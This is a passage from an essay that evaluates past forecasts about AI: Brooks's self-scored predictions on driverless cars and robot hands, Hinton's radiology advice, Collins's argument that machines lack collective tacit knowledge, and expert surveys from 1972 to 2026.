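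The optimists' dates were wrong by five to ten years or more, and the sceptics were wrong to say that computers would never drive in traffic. A defender of the sceptics can point out that the cars sometimes need help from remote assistants, and that the car on Brooks's street failed to work out what other people were going to do, which is the sort of failure the sceptics would have predicted. But the sceptics had not forecast that computers would drive with occasional help from a person.

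### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Reading an X-ray is a perceptual skill that doctors struggle to put into words, but it doesn't require a body, and hospitals keep millions of labelled images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, a period that ends this autumn.

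Hinton's forecast about the task has held up better than his advice about the job. Programs now match specialists at some narrow tasks. The strongest evidence is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For half of the women, a program first scored the images for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read each of the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, from two per woman to slightly more than one, and the screening found 29 per cent more cancers. Results published in January 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. An increase would have suggested that the program was causing doctors to miss some cancers.

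General diagnosis has been harder. In September 2025 researchers in India published Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Specialists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent and the language model GPT-5 30 per cent. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent, ahead of the trainees, so the gap with specialists may well have narrowed further since. Hinton's five-year date was too early, and his ten-year date probably was too for radiology as a whole.

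The advice was much worse than the forecast. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancies were also near a record. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, roughly 48 per cent more than ten years earlier. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The clinic was also using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, to sharpen images, measure organs and flag possible clots.

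Some arithmetic shows how both can rise together. If *D* is the demand for scans compared with today, *s* is the share of a radiologist's time spent on reading images, and *a* is the fraction of that reading a program takes over, the number of radiologists needed changes by a factor of

*D*(1 − *sa*).

Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and talk to patients, and one study of three hospitals found that they spent 36 per cent of their time reading scans. If a program did half the reading, each radiologist would save 18 per cent of their time. A 22 per cent rise in demand would cancel that saving, which would take about five years if demand grew by 4 per cent a year. A program that did all the reading would remove more than a third of the posts if demand stayed constant, but it would not abolish the job.

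Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair account of the forecast, but his advice to stop training radiologists was still bad. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, they would have had no new radiologists from about 2021, when they were already short of them.

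Brooks cites Hinton's remark as a typical failed prophecy, and says radiologists are still needed because they use causal reasoning to understand anomalies. That may be part of the reason, but the tacit skill of seeing a tumour did not protect their jobs, since programs learned that part of the work first.

### Hands and the sense of touch

Robot hands have improved more slowly. Most of those in use are still suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. In 2025 Tesla and the robotics company Figure said they would train humanoid robots mainly on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that this cannot work because video leaves out touch.

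A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles with the matches, drops one, fails to pick it up, and takes about four times as long.

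The robot companies hope to repeat the success of programs that learned from examples to recognise speech, label photographs and write text. Brooks's more original argument is that engineers had already chosen how to represent those examples. Speech programs, for instance, often start from frequency bands that telephone engineers had found sufficient for a listener to understand a caller. Cameras and writing likewise record what a distant viewer or reader needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to capture touch, store it and replay it to another person, so Brooks concludes that the companies have the wrong data. He also argues that they are teaching the wrong thing, because their robots learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

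The match films support a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, so sensation in her fingertips made her much quicker but was not essential. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, which a robot might not be able to do, but a robot can have a camera in its palm.

Two demonstrations count against him. His colleague Benjie Holson had proposed fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do but humanoid robots could not. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence published videos of robots doing several of them, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robots had cameras and two-fingered grippers but no touch sensors in their fingers, and had learned each task from several hours of human demonstrations. They succeeded in about half their attempts. They could not turn a shirt sleeve right side out because the gripper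 would not fit inside it.

In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes with no human control. The robot also picked single pills out of a box and pushed a measured 5 millilitres from a syringe, using cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. So Brooks may be right that video alone is not enough, but companies can add touch sensors and keep training. Researchers at MIT have also built a glove that moves a robot hand in parallel with the wearer's own, to record touch data while a person does a task.

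Companies choose which videos to publish, and using a dishwasher in a tidy kitchen is much easier than doing chores in an unfamiliar home. Brooks complained in January that when humanoids handled objects in front of an audience, a person was always controlling them remotely. In July he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. These are good reasons to doubt that humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years, as some investors had told him they would. They support his own forecast less well. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He later added that it might improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

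### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks has made himself more accountable than most forecasters. In 2018 he promised to review his dated predictions every January until 2050, and he has done so eight times. He predicts that each event will happen "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) marks a "no earlier than" prediction as correct if the year arrives without the event.

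Such a prediction is much easier to get right than one with a latest date. If *F*(*y*) is the probability that an event happens before year *y*, "no earlier than *y*" is correct with probability 1 − *F*(*y*). Suppose a forecaster thinks that a robot is equally likely to arrive in any of the twenty years from 2021 to 2040. "No earlier than 2023" then has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. If new technology usually takes longer than even this forecaster expects, the chance is higher still, and if the robot never arrives, the forecast is correct. Of Brooks's 18 original predictions about cars, 14 give only an earliest date and three say "not in my lifetime", so only one could be marked wrong for being too optimistic.

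He predicted that no American freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. When that year came, he called himself "technically correct", because nobody was working on such a lane. He has often said since that he was too optimistic.

The forecasts have some value despite the easy marking. In 2018 executives were promising driverless cars within two or three years. Brooks's earliest dates contradicted them, and his forecasts were clearly better than theirs. But a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside everything would also have beaten the executives on the same items, so pessimism counts as much as judgment in this comparison. The few forecasts in which Brooks said something would happen by a given date are a better test, and his record on those is mixed. He was right that a private American company would launch people into orbit by 2021, but wrong that a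 second would do so by 2022 and that weekly tourist flights to the edge of space would be running by 2026.

Brooks has also changed how he judges the predictions. His 2018 post did not say whether a taxi with remote human help counts as driverless. In January 2019 he ruled out any service in which a person operated the car remotely. Two years later he rejected Waymo's service in Chandler because the cars had "remote overseers", who might only be watching. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he said would take much longer but that, in his view, fall short of what the companies promised. In July 2026 he relaxed the rule for one prediction, that driverless taxis will not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Services with remote helpers now count towards the 50. The change makes little difference to the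 prediction, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove it wrong.

In the same post he scored seven predictions, including that one, before their dates had arrived. He conceded that he had been too optimistic about the weekly tourist flights and counted the other six as correct. One of the six is that no robot will give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He is very likely right about most of them, but a forecast gives information only if it can still be scored as wrong, and he has already scored these as correct.

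Brooks did not relax the rule for his prediction about driverless taxis, where it would matter most. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". Waymo has offered rides to anyone in San Francisco since June 2024. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years early. He did not count it because people help the cars and Waymo chooses exactly where to stop, which is sometimes half a block from his house.

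The second reason is weak, because Brooks's 2018 list contrasted arbitrary points with marked stops like those for buses, and a Waymo car stops at or near the address its passenger enters. The first reason has some force, because in 2018 most people imagined cars that needed no human help. But if remote help is acceptable in fifty cities, it should be acceptable in one. By the rule Brooks adopted in July 2026, this forecast was wrong by about eight years, though his table still lists it as open.

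He graded himself more generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now marks this as correct because language models became famous in 2023. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains in his January 2026 post. In 2021 he had classed GPT-3, an early language model, among the year's "overhyped stupidities".

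Brooks may have judged another of his predictions too harshly. In 2018 he expected conversational programs that keep long-term context to be in use by 2025. He says this was too optimistic, because language models remember nothing beyond the current conversation. By 2025, however, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. Brooks objects that this kind of program still does not follow the flow of people's lives, but his original prediction did not include that condition.

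## Harry Collins's objection that some knowledge exists only in social life

The Waymo on Brooks's street could steer and brake well, but it failed to work out what the people around the lorry were going to do. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, holds that controlling a car and anticipating people rest on different kinds of knowledge, and that only the second kind is an obstacle in principle for machines. He came to this view by watching how scientists learn from one another, and he spent 45 years studying the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

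### Why some knowledge stays tacit

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, published in 2010, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising what a learner needs to hear. Collins found an example in the early 1970s among scientists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Their circuit diagrams showed a wire running from a capacitor to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was as big as a car battery, so people stood it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that this kept the wire short. A long wire has too much inductance, a tendency to resist sudden changes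 in current. Scientists could copy the frame without knowing this, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

Polanyi's cyclist has *somatic* tacit knowledge. People cannot balance by following the formula because their brains and bodies are too slow. Replying to two reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that this limit is an accident of human bodies. Gravity there is a sixth of the Earth's, so a tilting bicycle takes about 2.4 (√6) times as long to fall. If gravity were weaker still, a rider would have time to calculate each correction. Engineers have also built small robots that can balance a bicycle.

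Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to know whether a driver has seen her, whether a wave of the hand means "go ahead", and which rules everybody ignores. The answers differ between Amsterdam and Delhi, and they change over the years without announcement. Collins calls this *collective* tacit knowledge because it belongs to a society and because individuals can keep up with it only by living there. He compares a fluent speaker to a thermometer in a liquid. The temperature it shows is a property of the liquid and changes when the liquid warms or cools.

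People can state relational knowledge once somebody asks the right question, and scientists can explain somatic knowledge or build a machine that reproduces it. Collins thinks nobody can do either for collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He added in his reply that the book contained no prophecy, since some genius might explain social life tomorrow.

Most skills mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but somebody still has to judge how uneven a loaf can be before customers will object. People also supply this kind of judgment for their machines without noticing. For example, a calculator converts 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and its owner knows to say "175" when a doctor asks for their height.

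Tasks are easy to misclassify. One of the reviewers, the physician Stephen Henry, thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably recognise a rash as it changed shape, colour and place, because this took collective knowledge. Within ten years, neural networks trained on labelled photographs matched dermatologists at naming common skin conditions, at least in tests using photographs.

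### The argument and its weakest premise

Applied to human-level AI, Collins's objection has this form:

1. Using language as well as people do requires collective tacit knowledge.
2. Only taking part in a society can give anyone this knowledge.
3. Machines do not take part in a society.
4. So machines cannot use language as well as people do.

The argument is valid, and it does not depend on whether a machine has a body. Collins thinks Dreyfus overemphasized the body. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020), a review of one of Collins's later books, reports his observation that people born with severe physical disabilities can still become completely fluent.

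The first premise is plausible. People who learn a language from a textbook and then move to a country where it is spoken find that the textbook left out a lot.

The second premise is much harder to defend, partly because of Collins's own work. He never built a gravitational-wave detector, but he talked to the people who did until he could discuss their work as they do. In a test in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists read the answers. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and two chose Collins. He calls this ability interactional expertise, and explains it by saying "language contains practice". If so, a newcomer can learn much of what a community knows by talking with its members, without doing their work. Collins would say that he still had to be there, talking. But if language can convey a practice, it is an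 open question how much of that practice can be learned from writing.

The third premise depends on what counts as taking part in social life. Millions of people talk to a language model, and its developers use some of those conversations, along with people's ratings of its answers, to train later versions. This is less participation than a child has while growing up, but more than any expert system had.

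### The predictions of 1990 and 2018

Collins published *Artificial Experts* in 1990, when most commercial AI programs still consisted of hand-written rules. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls his argument from that time that people who follow a rule well often know when to break it, and that a machine without this knowledge will fail a Turing test designed to expose the gap.

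He was right about that kind of program. He notes that as late as the 2010s, the organisers of a contest in New York invited the most advanced AI systems to resolve sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and the companies either stayed away or entered machines that did very badly. IDM's *Turing Test*, an article on why the test still matters, recommends such sentences as a harder test than ordinary conversation, arguing that they require knowing the physical world as well as someone who has handled the objects. By 2019, trained networks could pass this test without having handled any objects.

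In 1997 Collins proposed another test, in which a machine must edit a passage as a competent person would. An editor who sees the sentence "He always spelled *weird* as *wierd*" leaves *wierd* uncorrected. Language models now do this routinely.

Collins made two firmer predictions in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), both quoted in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. He predicted that a computer would have to be fully embedded in normal human society before it could speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and fully match human intelligence. He also predicted that incremental progress with existing techniques would never produce a fully embedded computer.

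As evidence, Collins had used Google Translate to put "I field at short leg", an expression from cricket, into other languages and back. The phrase came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, because people play cricket where those languages are spoken. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". Baum repeated the Chinese test two years later and got "I am in short leg field". He criticised the book on several points but thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master language. In 2025 and 2026, ordinary language models could translate the phrase and explain where the fielder stands.

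How badly the first prediction failed depends on how one reads it. A strict reader can say that it still stands, because a machine must do all three things to refute it and no machine has full human-like intelligence. If it is read as three separate predictions, the one about fluency was wrong within about five years. Collins conceded in 2024 that language models write fluent English "brilliantly" and that their training is much closer to human socialisation than anything before it. The severe test, which Baum describes as a long interrogation by highly skilled judges on a wide range of subjects, is still open. It is far harder than the five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won in 2025.

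The second prediction is difficult to score at all, because Collins gave no test for being "fully embedded".

### What children get and language models do not

In his 2024 paper, Collins bases the objection on a new claim, that language models lack *primary socialisation*, which is what small children learn at home. A parent calls the same object by the same name every time, and Collins speculates that this is how a child first grasps that the world is stable and that some statements are true. School and then a profession come later. In his account, a language model starts partway through the school years and takes in everything on the internet at once, including the conspiracy theories. Collins adds that a newborn who could somehow read, but whose only upbringing was the internet, would be no better off.

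Collins uses this to explain why chatbots make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had a wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people. Developers have to correct this afterwards by training the model on human ratings, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

Collins himself says that his account of childhood is speculation. A simpler explanation for the invented books is that developers train and test models in ways that reward a confident guess more than "I don't know". If that is the main cause, developers can reduce the problem by changing what they reward, without giving models an equivalent of childhood. Models should then invent things less often as developers adjust the scoring, whereas on Collins's view the rate should stay much the same until somebody changes how models first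 learn.

### The fringe paper that no language model read

Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, set out the latest version of the objection in 2026. They start from an earlier study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design. Collins asked whether they would follow it up. One of them called the paper professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it.

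Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The paper looked like a typical, outdated attack on relativity, and its style was subtly wrong. Collins thinks the physicists' reactions rested on a long apprenticeship that had taught them where to direct their attention. Collins and Thorne conclude that experts learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join.

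Collins and Thorne did not test any language model on the paper. They argue from how the models are trained, and they allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. At least four of the eight reasons concern things that anyone can look up: the journal, the author's other papers, his record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that a statistical filter would throw out every radical idea along with the cranks. That is a fair worry, but the physicists also knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein, and they ignored the paper anyway.

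Collins and Thorne put two questions to language models. They asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. They meant this as a baseline for seeing whether the answers would shift if American politics changed what people publish about vaccines.

The other question was a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, which has a 1/3 chance of holding the car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and shows her a goat. Box B now has a 2/3 chance of holding the car, the chance that B and C had together, so she should switch. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked what a contestant should do if she had survived an apocalypse. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. She should then keep box A, which has a 2/3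 chance of holding a goat, compared with 1/3 for box B.

All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that the goat might now be the better prize. Collins and Thorne got 14 replies from people and used ten, all of which raised this possibility. They rejected two replies that gave no explanation and two from people who were still disputing the original puzzle. Even if none of those four considered this possibility, ten out of 14 is far more than none out of 20.

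However, the comparison was unfair because the people had the original problem and its solution explained to them before they got the new version, while the models got only the new version. Somebody who has just heard the standard answer will naturally suspect that the odd new detail is there for a reason. The 20 models were also less varied than they might seem, since half of them came from OpenAI and Google.

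### Are the models learning, or only the people?

Collins and Thorne use the puzzle to argue that models seem to get cleverer because people write more down, and that models will fail again on each new puzzle. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a Monty Hall game with glass doors, and it recommended switching although the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online in the meantime, or that developers had put in the answer by hand. They accept that better designs and training also improve the models, but do not think these lead to general intelligence. They expected models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once their paper was in circulation.

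One of Collins and Thorne's own observations counts against this. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried solid doors again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Presumably nobody had discussed that version online, and Collins and Thorne admit that they are still puzzled by how ChatGPT managed it. The obvious explanation is that it had learned not just the answer about glass doors but the more general point that any clue to where the car is changes the problem.

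They also describe a failure of the opposite kind, which they call overshadowing. A model trained on many discussions of a famous problem gives the famous answer even when the question has changed. GPT-4o, for instance, gave a 50 per cent chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box. Collins and Thorne say that overshadowing could also describe the apocalypse result. If so, the result is weak evidence that machines lack social knowledge, because the model may have learned that hungry people want goats and failed to apply it. People make this mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

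In June 2026 Collins's group followed this with a list of 13 kinds of failure in language models, with an example of each. Three concern a lack of reflexivity, roughly a failure to assess one's own expertise before making a claim. Four concern how the models deal with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The group attributes all of them mainly to the sources from which models get their information. The list is useful to anyone checking a model's work, but one example of each kind cannot show how common a failure is or whether it is becoming rarer, both of which a forecaster needs to know.

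### Davies's test for tacit knowledge

One reply to Collins is that language models already have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) defends this claim in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge.

A standard example illustrates what the definition requires, using a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the 20 words and combines them. They give the same answers, and perhaps neither can explain how. But a single internal state helps the second speaker understand all ten sentences that contain a given name, so if she forgets that name, she loses all ten. On Davies's account, only she has tacit knowledge of what the name means. Davies requires that a system's behaviour can be described in terms of meaning,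 that its internal states have a suitable structure, and that a common cause explains each common pattern in its behaviour.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, because of features of their architecture. Relevant evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered one small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave answers consistent with this change when they reworded the question, so all those answers seem to have drawn on a single stored association. Later tests found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, which suggests that the structure is patchy.

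Budding's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can hold only knowledge that somebody has stated. It does not answer Collins, who agrees that machines can reproduce much of what people cannot put into words. His claim is about where one kind of knowledge comes from. A model could meet all of Davies's conditions and still contain no knowledge of how people behave at a junction in Delhi.

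### How much of a society gets into text

A more direct reply is to dispute the second premise. People constantly write about what is rude, what went wrong at a wedding and why a colleague's joke fell flat. They also argue in public about each other's behaviour, which shows where the rules bend. A model that learns to predict such text must pick up many of the conventions behind it, much as a program that watches experts can pick up habits that the experts never mention. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's remark that a trained program's performance "appears human because it is human". He and Blackwell intend this as a criticism, but it also explains how a machine could acquire collective knowledge without taking part in social life.

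This reply has limits. In the early years of the gas laser, a model that had read every published paper would have failed, as did the scientists who relied on those papers, because nobody had yet written that the length of the wire mattered. But a photograph of a working laser might have supplied the missing knowledge, which was only relational by Collins's own classification. The harder cases are quickly changing conventions that a small group never writes down.

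Collins and Thorne expect models to learn from speech before long, and can imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists to pick up their talk. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and that learning from unlimited speech would be dangerous because developers could not control what a model picked up. These are serious practical points, but they are no longer an objection in principle. About ten years before his review, Baum surveyed specialists in artificial general intelligence. Most thought an AI could probably manage with text or voice alone, and he suspects they were right.

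### Persuasion and research in 2026

Persuasion is a good test of social knowledge because a speaker has to sense what a stranger will find reasonable and what will annoy them. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines outside society cannot use language as well as people do. A defender of Collins could answer that a machine may win by producing more relevant facts than any person can, and that persuading strangers draws on the widely shared part of a culture, which is also the part people have written about most.

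The result was different in research, which draws on the knowledge of small groups. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Collins would expect this, since he thinks newcomers to a field learn from its members what makes a result convincing. But these are only two cases, and the agents may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as difficulty keeping a long project on course.

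Mathematics is a harder case for Collins. Collins and Thorne write that language models fail as soon as a new kind of question arises that nobody has written about. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 somebody used an AI model to find a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem about when a formula made of polynomials can be run backwards. The counterexample was not in the literature for the model to copy, and a short calculation is enough to check it. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and only puzzles remain. They could put this result there, but the exception would then have to cover some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

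Chuma and colleagues also report a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that fits Collins's view better. When AI solves a problem, the person who prompted it often cannot answer questions or give a talk about the solution, and fewer seminars and collaborations follow. This loss of shared understanding hurts mathematics, but it does not limit which theorems a machine can prove, because a proof can be correct before any community understands it.

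### What would refute Collins

Collins called his classification a hostage to fortune and a falsifiable claim, and he has said that a Turing test based purely on language can be an excellent test of human-like intelligence. So he accepts that a machine's performance could prove him wrong. A machine that learned only from stored text and ratings and passed the severe test would refute his first prediction of 2018, unless he replied that the text and ratings had embedded it in society. To rule out that reply, someone would have to settle what counts as embedding before the test.

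A version of the game Collins played in 2006 would be a better test. A model would get the published papers of a small, active field, but no access to its members or their unpublished messages. The model and a member of the field would then answer new questions, including some about which recent ideas deserve attention, and other members would try to tell them apart. If these judges did no better than chance over many rounds, the second premise would be false for that field. If models kept failing while outsiders who had spent time with the group passed, as Collins did, the premise would look much stronger.

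The claim that models improve only because people write more for them to learn from can be tested more easily. Researchers could write a hundred puzzles like the one about the apocalypse, keep them off the internet, and give them to each new generation of models and to people who receive identical instructions. If Collins and Thorne are right, models will do about as badly on these puzzles every year. If the scores rise steadily while the puzzles stay secret, the models have learned something that nobody wrote down for them.

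## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 1972 to 2026

Most of the forecasters discussed so far, from Turing to Collins, published their views because they had something definite to say. Surveys give a fairer picture of what a field believes because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. The organisers of a forecasting tournament put the same questions to everybody, fix the resolution criteria in advance, and apply a scoring rule to the answers when the questions fall due.

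### The poll of 1972

The oldest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, when Lighthill was preparing his report. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gave results from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. When asked how many years it would take to build a computer system with "intelligence at adult human level", about 27 per cent answered 20 years or less, 32 per cent between 20 and 50, and 42 per cent more than 50.

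The first group's forecasts had failed by 1992 and the second group's by 2022. Nearly six in ten respondents were therefore too optimistic, and the other forecasts cannot be judged yet. These scores are rough. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suspects that respondents had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The question also had no test for "adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

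Still, the respondents were much less optimistic than Simon. Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace notes that 63 people answered this question, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed has only eleven other forecasts from before 1980. The respondents also answered before Lighthill published his report, so it cannot explain their caution. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) similarly described machines as "still remote" from human intelligence. Michie himself wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

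### How AI Impacts asks its questions

Later surveys mostly put human-level AI closer, at 30 to 40 years away. A survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, reissued 2025), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that her team writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues, pays people to take part, and keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting only those with strong opinions. The team assigns many questions at random, so it can word a question differently for different groups and see whether the answers change.

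The survey team calculates the HLMI date from respondents' estimates. Some respondents name the years by which the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others are given fixed numbers of years and estimate the probability for each, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is where the average reaches 50 per cent. Under the full wording of the question, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, respondents are to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that no major disruption stops scientific work.

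| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the forecast date for AI that could do every task was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, which does not fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years off. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six, so it polled a slightly different population.

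The date for every occupation has been less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the date for every task hardly changed. By 2024 the date for every occupation had moved 66 years earlier. One possible reason for the gap between the two dates is the order of the questions. People are asked about all occupations after questions about particular ones, and picturing a surgeon or a lorry driver may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. If so, it is still unclear which answer is better, because thinking about particular jobs might correct a careless guess or make people give too much weight to whichever job seems hardest to automate.

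Smaller changes in wording matter too. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found an example in the 2016 answers about recognising images. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance of success would reach 50 per cent said 2020. Those asked for the chance of success by 2026 also said 50 per cent, although six more years should have raised it. Many of these researchers had probably never thought about such questions and made up an answer on the spot.

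A low response rate is less of a problem than it might seem. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers tend to expect human-level AI sooner than academics do. Both effects would make the published date slightly too late. The latest answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The organisers recommend treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

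### Which milestones came early

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also contain forecasts for 32 narrower milestones. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The table shows some of his entries and adds later results for the two mathematics entries and the laundry entry.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
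| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | arguably 2026 |
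| Beat the best players of *StarCraft* | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not yet |

The 2016 group did well at first. By 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the group's median dates, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players of *Angry Birds*, was outside the range that respondents had thought 90 per cent likely. They had been confident that a program would do this by 2023, and none had.

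The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a pattern in the errors, with progress slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Two results since 2023 suggest that progress in mathematics was also faster than expected. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, 26 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, looks like a result worthy of a top journal, although a person chose the problem. If it counts, it came 40 years earlier than forecast.

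The 2022 survey's forecasts seem to have been much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than respondents expected and none had arrived on time or late. The timing of his count weakens this evidence. He scored the survey about a year after it closed, when no milestone could yet be late because the earliest date on its list was 2024.

A fairer measure is how many milestones arrived so early that respondents had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by then. If the forecasts were accurate, about three of the 32 at most would have done so, but eight did. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. These five are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones, because they came from a single product.

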